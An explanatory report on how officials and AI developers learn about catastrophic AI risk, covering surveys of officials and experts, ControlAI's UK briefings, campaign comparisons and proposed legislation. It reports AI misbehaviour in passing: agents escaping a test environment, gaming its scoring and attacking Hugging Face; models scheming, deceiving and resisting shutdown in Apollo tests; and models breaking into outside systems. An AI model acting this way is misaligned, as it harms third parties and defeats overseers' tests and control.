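# How policymakers and AI developers learn about catastrophic AI risk: methods, cases and evidence

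## What officials and developers need to understand, and how a change in understanding is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to harm across a whole society or all of humanity, through misuse, loss of control or gradual change. Governments and AI companies already make decisions that affect this risk, such as which tests a model must pass before release and who may stop a release that looks dangerous. Few of the officials involved have a technical background. Advocacy groups, think tanks and universities try to inform them through briefings, courses, exercises and demonstrations, and the organisers often report success. Readers can judge these claims only if they know what the participants were supposed to understand and what exactly changed.

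### Three kinds of risk

Misuse means that a person, a group or a state uses AI to do harm on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists (FAS) booklet for policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, uses cyber attacks as its example. AI tools can speed up the steps of an attack, from scouting a target to writing the code that breaks into it, so an attacker needs less time, money and skill. Even a limited breach can spread through connected systems and disrupt critical infrastructure.

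Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A small example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a cyber-security test's closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to work out how the test scored them and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A catastrophic loss of control would involve far more capable systems, perhaps superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

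AI could also cause a catastrophe through gradual social change, without an attacker or a runaway machine. Employers might hand work to AI one department at a time, each for good commercial reasons, until most people have no labour left to bargain with and governments no longer depend on their taxes. Researchers call an extreme form of this gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, with 272 experts in late 2025. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Even assuming that the world adopts pragmatic safeguards, the panel gave each of five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Two of the five were slow social harms, the centralisation of power and inequality with unemployment.

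An official who understands how AI helps hackers may still know nothing about the other two kinds of risk, so the topic of a briefing limits what officials can learn from it.

### Who the learners are

Legislators vote on laws and budgets and question witnesses in hearings. Their staff draft the bills and largely control what reaches the member. The US Congress has about 12,000 of these aides, with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Ministers set a government's position, negotiate with other countries and take charge in an emergency. Civil servants write the detailed rules, run or commission tests of AI models and decide what the state buys. At AI companies, researchers choose what to build and what to test for, and they can object or resign. Executives decide whether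 to train a model, release it or hold it back. A change of mind has a more immediate effect in a chief executive, who can halt a release that week, than in a backbench legislator, who has one vote and a chance to persuade others.

Some legislatures have lost much of their in-house expertise. Noveck (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, said that congressional committees had roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's own research, audit and budget offices had 45% less expertise than in the mid-1970s. Congress also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the office had produced some 750 reports in 23 years, each approved by a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. Congressional offices have to get the expertise they can't find inside Congress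 from visitors, many of whom want something in return.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

When an organiser reports that officials now understand AI risk better, this could mean that the officials are more familiar with the subject, have changed their risk estimate (the probability a person gives to a stated catastrophic outcome, usually by a stated date), give the subject higher priority, have made a public commitment such as a signature, or have made an actual decision.

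Ruth Keller is an invented legislator who sits on a transport committee and has never thought much about AI. In January she attends a half-day course. Afterwards she can explain what a frontier model is (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and how a company tests one for dangerous abilities. Her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 stays at 2%. In March a scientist she admires tells her over dinner that he is frightened. She raises her estimate to 10% because she trusts him, though she has learned nothing new about the technology. She doesn't act on the new estimate, because the hospital in her district is about to close. By May the hospital is safe and constituents are writing to her about AI. AI becomes her top priority, though her estimate is still 10%. In June an advocacy group asks her to sign a statement in favour of binding rules. She signs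 because eleven colleagues from her party already have and she loses nothing by it. In October her party's leadership opposes a bill containing such rules, and she votes against it. A colleague who didn't attend the course, talk to the scientist or sign the statement votes for the bill because it also protects privacy.

An evaluator who followed Keller could report a success or a failure depending on the month and the question. Surveys mostly rely on people to rate their own familiarity, though a test of knowledge would be better. To measure priority, pollsters often borrow the one-sentence text of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can agree with that sentence whether they estimate the risk at 1% or 60%.

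Commitments are easy to count but may not lead to policy decisions. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2026 it reported 125 signatories, from several parties, to a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

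In real surveys, as in Keller's case, one measure can shift while another barely changes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 (524 people) and 2023 (504), before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But there was no statistically significant change in the specific effects officials expected from AI, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs. The share with a negative overall outlook to 2100 rose from 35% to 55%, although that question was also part of a separate experiment within the survey.

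### What can spoil the evidence

Even with the right outcome in view, a before-and-after comparison can mislead.

Self-selection bias arises when people who choose to take part in a study differ from those who do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard and answered questionnaires before and after it. Before the event, 93% of them agreed with the "global priority" sentence, compared with 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in polls with the same wording. Agreement therefore had little room to rise, and it reached 96% afterwards. Strong agreement had more room and rose from 73% to 85%. Neither increase shows how a sceptical committee would respond to the same talk.

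Demand effects occur when participants change their answers to match what they guess the organiser hopes to hear. If an advocate speaks for forty minutes about extinction and then hands out a questionnaire on the subject, participants can easily guess which answers the advocate wants. Politicians may be especially prone to this because their job involves being agreeable to visitors. Anonymous forms help reduce the effect, as does a second questionnaire given some weeks later by someone with no link to the event.

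Without a comparison group, an evaluator cannot separate the effect of a briefing from that of the news. The rise in support for regulation that Hatz and colleagues found may be partly due to ChatGPT, but they cannot rule out other influences, and because the two waves used different samples, the study did not record whether any individual changed their mind. Controlled experiments with legislators are possible, however. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and a control version gave only the organisation's background. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on links and signing up for or attending a webinar,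 so the experiment is good evidence of what gets legislative offices' attention but doesn't show whether it affected their judgment. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, went further, using field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from others and group deliberation affect the positions legislators take. He studied legislation in general, but the method would also apply to AI.

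The last weakness is that organisers tend to evaluate themselves. They choose which outcome to measure, when to measure it and which cases to publish, and their funding may depend on the results. Outsiders can check the names on ControlAI's list of signatories, but it is much harder for them to check what happened in the meetings, or how many signatories would have signed without a meeting.

### What officials say they know

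Policymakers' self-reported familiarity with AI starts low. *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a June 2023 poll for the network Appraise in which 44% of UK MPs felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it means for citizens and society. A little over half of the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. In the same survey, 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gives a busy councillor little reason to study the subject. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the probability of a great-power war. ControlAI's staff also got the impression from their own meetings that parliamentarians knew little about AI.

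In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report survey answers collected from 129 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of these offices, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The response rate was about 2%, so legislators with an interest in AI may well have been over-represented. The survey also asked whom legislators should listen to on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions both parties put academic researchers second on average. How legislators receive a briefing may therefore depend as much on who delivers it as on its content.

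Polls from 2026 mostly record how officials use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten US federal policymakers use it at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. The pollster, Penta Group, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff. According to the same report, quoted in Currier (2026), 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year before. That makes AI about as common a source as experts and web searches, so some officials may now be learning about AI from AI. A trainer from the POPVOX Foundation, which teaches congressional offices to use these tools, says in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* that some staff are very comfortable with them and others have never used them.

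Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 used AI in their work, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes confusion about how to regulate the technology and who should do it. Congressional aides have firmer views on who should regulate it, with 57% favouring a combination of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies. None of the published figures from these polls is a probability of catastrophe, so there is no baseline for officials' views on the outcome that experts argue about most.

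### Why teaching and persuading are hard to separate

Experts do not agree on the size of catastrophic AI risk, so a teacher cannot mark a learner's estimate of it against expert consensus, as is possible in most subjects.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers since 2016, conducted its latest large survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. On the general question, which asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, compared with a median of 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers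 gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The estimates behind the median of 10% vary too widely for it to be taught as the answer. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lower quartile was 1%, the upper quartile 25%, and the highest answers 100%. An older chart he discusses, from 2022, starts at 0.1%. Prominent individuals also differ widely. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are for different questions, dates and conditions, and the people who volunteer them in interviews are not a random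 sample.

Researchers also dispute the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. That is a fair defence against the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it does not show who declined to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different selection problem, that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Wording does matter elsewhere in the survey. In the 2024 answers,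 the median date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098.

A reader responding to Hanania argues that the exact number hardly matters, because a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction are both far too high and should prompt very similar policies. Researchers may agree to some extent on policy without agreeing on the number. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. But some experts put the risk at a tiny fraction of 1%, or think a slowdown carries dangers of its own, and the reader's argument doesn't account for them.

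Another reply is that rising concern is a sign of learning, because well-informed people worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. But the correlation could equally arise because worried people read more about safety.

Education here means helping a person judge a question better, whatever they conclude, while advocacy aims at a particular conclusion. Both can be honest, and a single meeting can contain both, as ControlAI's briefings do when they end with a request for public support. The FAS booklet mixes them more mildly. It presents the views that AI is overhyped, that it could lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades, then makes its own policy recommendations. A practical way to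 tell education from advocacy is to ask whether the organiser would count it as a success if a participant left with a lower risk estimate and good reasons for it.

Even without settling how likely a catastrophe is, one can teach and test what current models can do, what a given safety test measured, what a bill would require, and why informed people disagree. The booklet suggests questions for policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence the person relies on, what evidence would change their mind about a particular risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive in time to act. The last question concerns what specialists call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on incomplete evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. An official who can ask both a worried researcher and a dismissive one these questions, and follow their answers,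 has learned something, whatever probability she ends up with.

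## One-to-one briefings: ControlAI in the UK Parliament

ControlAI meets politicians one at a time, explains why it thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a statement. Leticia García Martínez, the adviser who leads this work in the UK, has published two accounts of it, which cover what the politicians heard and how many signed. Campaign groups rarely describe their lobbying in such detail, but nearly all the figures come from ControlAI itself.

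### How a briefing runs

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez (2025) explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to members she had no connection with, and more of them accepted than she expected. She wrote repeatedly to those who didn't answer, because she thought a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox that day.

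A meeting lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They begin with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. García Martínez explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She starts there because if she herself said that AI might wipe out humanity, the politician would ask how, and she feels that an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Once the politician has read the names, García Martínez can ask why the people building this technology are so worried about it.

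Her answer is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line and must broadly understand how it works. To make a modern AI model, they feed large amounts of data into a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain that learns patterns from the data. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it, and inspecting the network reveals little about how it works. She quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how it works.

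She waits until then to give an example of troubling behaviour, often a 2024 experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found that some of them could scheme. Apollo's video of the main results is less than two minutes long. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive its users or resist being shut down.

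This order suits a beginner, because scheming makes little sense to someone who thinks engineers specify everything a program does. But the politician also needs to know how the test worked. Apollo's paper is about "in-context" scheming, meaning the researchers supplied the models' goals and circumstances in the text of the test. This detail is missing from the headline of a newspaper article García Martínez often cites, about a scheming ChatGPT that tried to prevent its own shutdown.

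She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She cites a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of the UK public wanted the same rule for AI developers. Then she asks the politician to sign ControlAI's statement and suggest colleagues who might be interested. ControlAI later encourages signatories to speak publicly and raise the subject in Parliament.

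García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch constant and uses the rest to try new arguments, watching which ones get a response. This should make the pitch more persuasive over time, but it won't remove wrong arguments that persuade people. She does, however, set herself rules: give every party the same message, say how certain a claim is, and admit when a question is outside her expertise.

### Relying on famous names

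A politician with 45 minutes and no technical training can reasonably give weight to what experts think. But the list contains only people who agreed to sign. A politician who sees only the list learns that some eminent people are worried, but not that AI Impacts found wide variation in researchers' estimates of the risk.

Some parliamentarians also object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. These examples are a good answer to the charge of self-interest, though they do not show how common such views are.

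### What politicians knew, and what they objected to

By May 2025, García Martínez judged from her conversations that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

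Some listeners found the warnings harder to believe because chatbots had not impressed them. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Others assumed that a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explains that a system only has to work out that another strategy would serve its goal better than the one its developer intended.

One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. The suggested reply is to ask whether boards always prevent harm. This exposes the parliamentarian's assumption, but whether a board would stop a particular project depends on its legal powers, what executives tell it and whom it answers to. To judge that, a politician would need to know much more about how AI companies are run.

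Others were defeatist. They asked how governments that can't get videos of suicides taken off the internet could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez answers that this is a reason to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. She is right that timing matters, but a ban on superintelligence would also need enforcement, probably in several countries at once, and the same doubts about government apply to that.

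Another parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do. García Martínez has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier in meetings.

### Making sense of the conversion rates

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 only to staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

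ControlAI has published two different conversion rates for its briefings. In May 2025, after ControlAI had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, García Martínez reported that one in three had signed when asked, or about 24 people. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives a rate of about 48.5% a year later, with totals of 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings.

The 48.5% rate is lower than the 78% implied by 125 signatures from 160 meetings because it covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed. It leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings were with politicians who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% of them would be about 78 people. Roughly 47 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, therefore seem to have signed without a briefing beforehand.

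Emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten signatures, according to the assessment. Many of the others probably came through colleagues. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and members found it easier to join once people they trusted had joined.

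The growing list of signatories may also explain why the conversion rate rose. If the first 70 meetings produced about 24 signatures and all 160 produced 78, the last 90 produced about 54, a rate of about 60%, though some of those may have come from politicians who were briefed early and signed late. A politician who signed in 2026 could see dozens of colleagues' names on the list, which made signing safer even if the briefings had not improved.

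Both rates describe only the people who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), says the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. The 125 signatories are about 8.9% of all lawmakers, which implies a total of some 1,400, so only about one in nine had a meeting. Because those lawmakers chose to meet ControlAI, there is no reason to expect half of the others to sign as well.

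### What a signature shows

ControlAI's statement has four sentences. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A politician who thinks the risk is zero could agree with this sentence, because it only reports what other people have said. The second states that specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services.

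The signatories themselves assert a danger only in the third sentence, where they state that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". That sentence does not mention extinction or include any estimate of how likely such systems are to be built, or when. In the last sentence, the signatories ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A Labour backbencher can sign that out of loyalty to the promise, and an opposition member can sign to criticise the government for the delay.

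A signature therefore does not show how large the signer thinks the risk is, although ControlAI and its allies sometimes describe signing in stronger terms. García Martínez writes that signatories acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk, and lgonza describes the statement as recognising that risk. Miotti says that signatories recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is closer to the statement's text.

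Signing the statement was still a meaningful step. Several MPs and staffers who saw it told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have now signed, and the earliest took a larger risk because few of their colleagues had done so. García Martínez points out that politicians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she trusts actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event, more than compliments.

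She goes further by calling a public stance a verifiable signal that politicians understand the issue. ControlAI has published no test of what they understood, though it could have run one cheaply. Because it planned to contact every member anyway, it could have randomized the order of invitations and had an outside researcher send the same short questionnaire to members invited early and members not yet invited. The difference between the two groups' answers would have shown the effect of being invited to a briefing, including any effect on members who declined.

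### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it had recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signature on a statement |
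| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backing for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backing for an EU referendum |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signature on a parliamentary motion |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Affiliation with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | Open letters |
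| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Membership of all-party groups |
| PSC Councillor Pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Voter pledge |

The authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied much of the data about itself. The authors end their assessment by recommending more funding for ControlAI.

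The ranking also depends on which signatories are counted. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and only about 46 of its signatories are MPs. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a shorter time, about two and a half times as many MPs a month as ControlAI. The Big Ask gained more signatories a year than ControlAI, and all of them were MPs. Greenpeace and the PSC collected pledges from voters and councillors, so their totals are weak evidence of how fast a campaign can recruit in Parliament.

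The reply to the first two comparisons, that those campaigns had advantages ControlAI lacked, is reasonable. The People's Pledge began with 61% public support for a referendum, well-connected organisers and an early signature from Boris Johnson. The Big Ask had at least 120 staff, and it asked members only to add their names to a motion, which is easy to do. ControlAI was asking about something most members had never considered. It is fair to conclude that a small team got an unfamiliar issue noticed unusually quickly.

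The Big Ask helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the authors accept that ControlAI has so far achieved much less than the People's Pledge, which contributed to constitutional change. Campaigns can also lose supporters in Parliament, as the Conservative Environment Network did when the 2024 election left it with only 49 MPs. ControlAI is less exposed to such a loss because its supporters come from several parties and many sit in the Lords, where they don't face elections.

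### Industry as a competing source of information

Several parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

Ministers hear far more from the AI industry than backbenchers hear from ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week, where industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had about one meeting across the whole government and none in that department.

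The authors note that ministers are supposed to meet the businesses they regulate, so a meeting isn't proof of improper influence. The figures also don't cover what anyone discussed. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can compile the same table for Parliament. The figures do show that the officials with the most power over AI policy get most of their outside information from companies with a financial interest in it.

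A minister who heard mainly from ControlAI would have a one-sided picture too. The two sources overlap, because the first evidence ControlAI presents relies on warnings from the heads of the same companies. A politician could usefully ask a company's lobbyist whether the firm still agrees with the statement its chief executive signed in 2023, and what it wants the government to do about the risk.

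### The same method in Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, and Miotti, a colleague and several outside researchers testified. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings. A hearing lets politicians question witnesses in public, unlike a private briefing with a single organisation.

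In Washington, most meetings are with congressional staff. Over a similar period, ControlAI, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees there, met 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. García Martínez thinks staff meetings are valuable because staffers ask more questions than politicians and are more open about what they don't understand. But these meetings rarely lead to a signature, so a conversion rate like the British one would be misleading.

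Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 similar meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in 2023. García Martínez recommends Wasil's account to anyone planning to do the same, but warns that US politics has changed a great deal since.

Basic knowledge was also scarce in the United States. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who found in December 2024 that at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of Congress did not know that people can't simply read how a large language model works. Mass_Driver also counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Many of them work on other subjects, but each company has far more people in Washington than ControlAI does.

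### From briefings to debates

Parliamentarians were discussing loss of control in public by the winter of 2025–26. In an AI safety debate on 10 December, an MP warned that without timely regulation it might be too late to bring AI back under control, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the 29 January debate, which was about an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support.

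Hunt's position goes beyond ControlAI's statement, which asks only for regulation. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he supports a call to stop developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly approves. In the debate (transcript on Westminster Brief), he argued that countries had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times and could do so again. ControlAI has also moved beyond its statement, which was a way to start the conversation. Its staff now argue for a ban, and the campaign's main public page, *Superintelligent AI*, also calls for one.

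Speeches are better evidence of understanding than signatures, because speakers have to explain the issue in their own words. One peer in the January debate described how a system might seek resources and protection from shutdown because these would help it reach almost any goal. The peer also said that most researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2023 median of 5%, which means at least half of that year's respondents answered 5% or less. The peer could explain the argument but seems to have overstated how many experts accept it.

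### The critics' case

The clearest objections to the campaign's aims came from other peers in the same debate. One had consulted colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and at the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. The peer described the range of expert opinion, from Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is far off and that language models won't lead to it. The peer preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to legally require companies to submit their models for safety tests.

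Another peer would have welcomed a moratorium but thought it impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. A third opposed the idea on principle, arguing that the urge to discover is part of human nature. This peer asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, and complained that Hunt had hidden the debate's real purpose behind a confusing title.

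These critics disagreed about whether a ban could work and what the UK should do in the meantime. Most of them accepted that advanced AI carries serious risks, and they weren't criticising the briefings. ControlAI's pitch is mainly about why AI is dangerous, so a politician convinced by it could still agree with any of them. García Martínez writes as though it were settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, but researchers still disagree about this. A more balanced briefing would include the enforcement problem and the disagreement among experts alongside the list of famous names.

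### The "kill switch" amendment

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had contributed to the text. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) could give ministers the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The emergency would have to involve a security or operational failure in an important computer network, caused at least partly by an AI system and serious enough to threaten critical services, national security or human life on a large scale. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises.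 A minister who used the power would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and companies could challenge certain enforcement measures in the High Court. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

Miotti said the power would help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligence in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. On a plain reading, the text is narrower than that, because the AI system behind the emergency must already be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A dangerous model that a company was still testing internally would not seem to qualify.

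The government did not endorse NC12, and MPs never voted on it. When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, MPs voted down three other amendments, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a minister defending the government's record in the Lords that day. The minister said that the AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI capabilities. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

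### The proposed ban and the government's answer

Sobel introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, and would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI able to cause serious damage to UK security because it can displace, circumvent or otherwise defeat the authorities responsible for controlling it. This definition avoids the argument about how to measure intelligence, but a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before it was finished.

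More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill, but the government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Asking for a ban is a larger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement, so the letter is better evidence of support for ControlAI's present policy than the 125 names on that statement. The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

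It is hard to tell how much of this the briefings caused. ControlAI helped to write both legislative texts, and Hunt acknowledged its support, so it clearly helped politicians who wanted to act. But the bill came only weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the United States, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. García Martínez had already named two other causes of rising interest in Parliament, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

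Burnham sounded much more worried by the end of November. He told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could do significant harm (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He said he would use Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on controlling AI, to be signed in November 2027. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office before Burnham took over, but he cited the government's own AI Security Institute as his authority when he spoke to the committee.

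## Role-playing an AI race: Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, people play the leaders of governments and AI companies. They compete for about four hours, over a decade or more of imagined history. By making the decisions themselves, players try to find out why a company that knows AI might be dangerous would carry on developing it, or why a government that wants a treaty might break it. A 45-minute briefing can explain why AI might be dangerous, but these decisions are harder to explain in that time.

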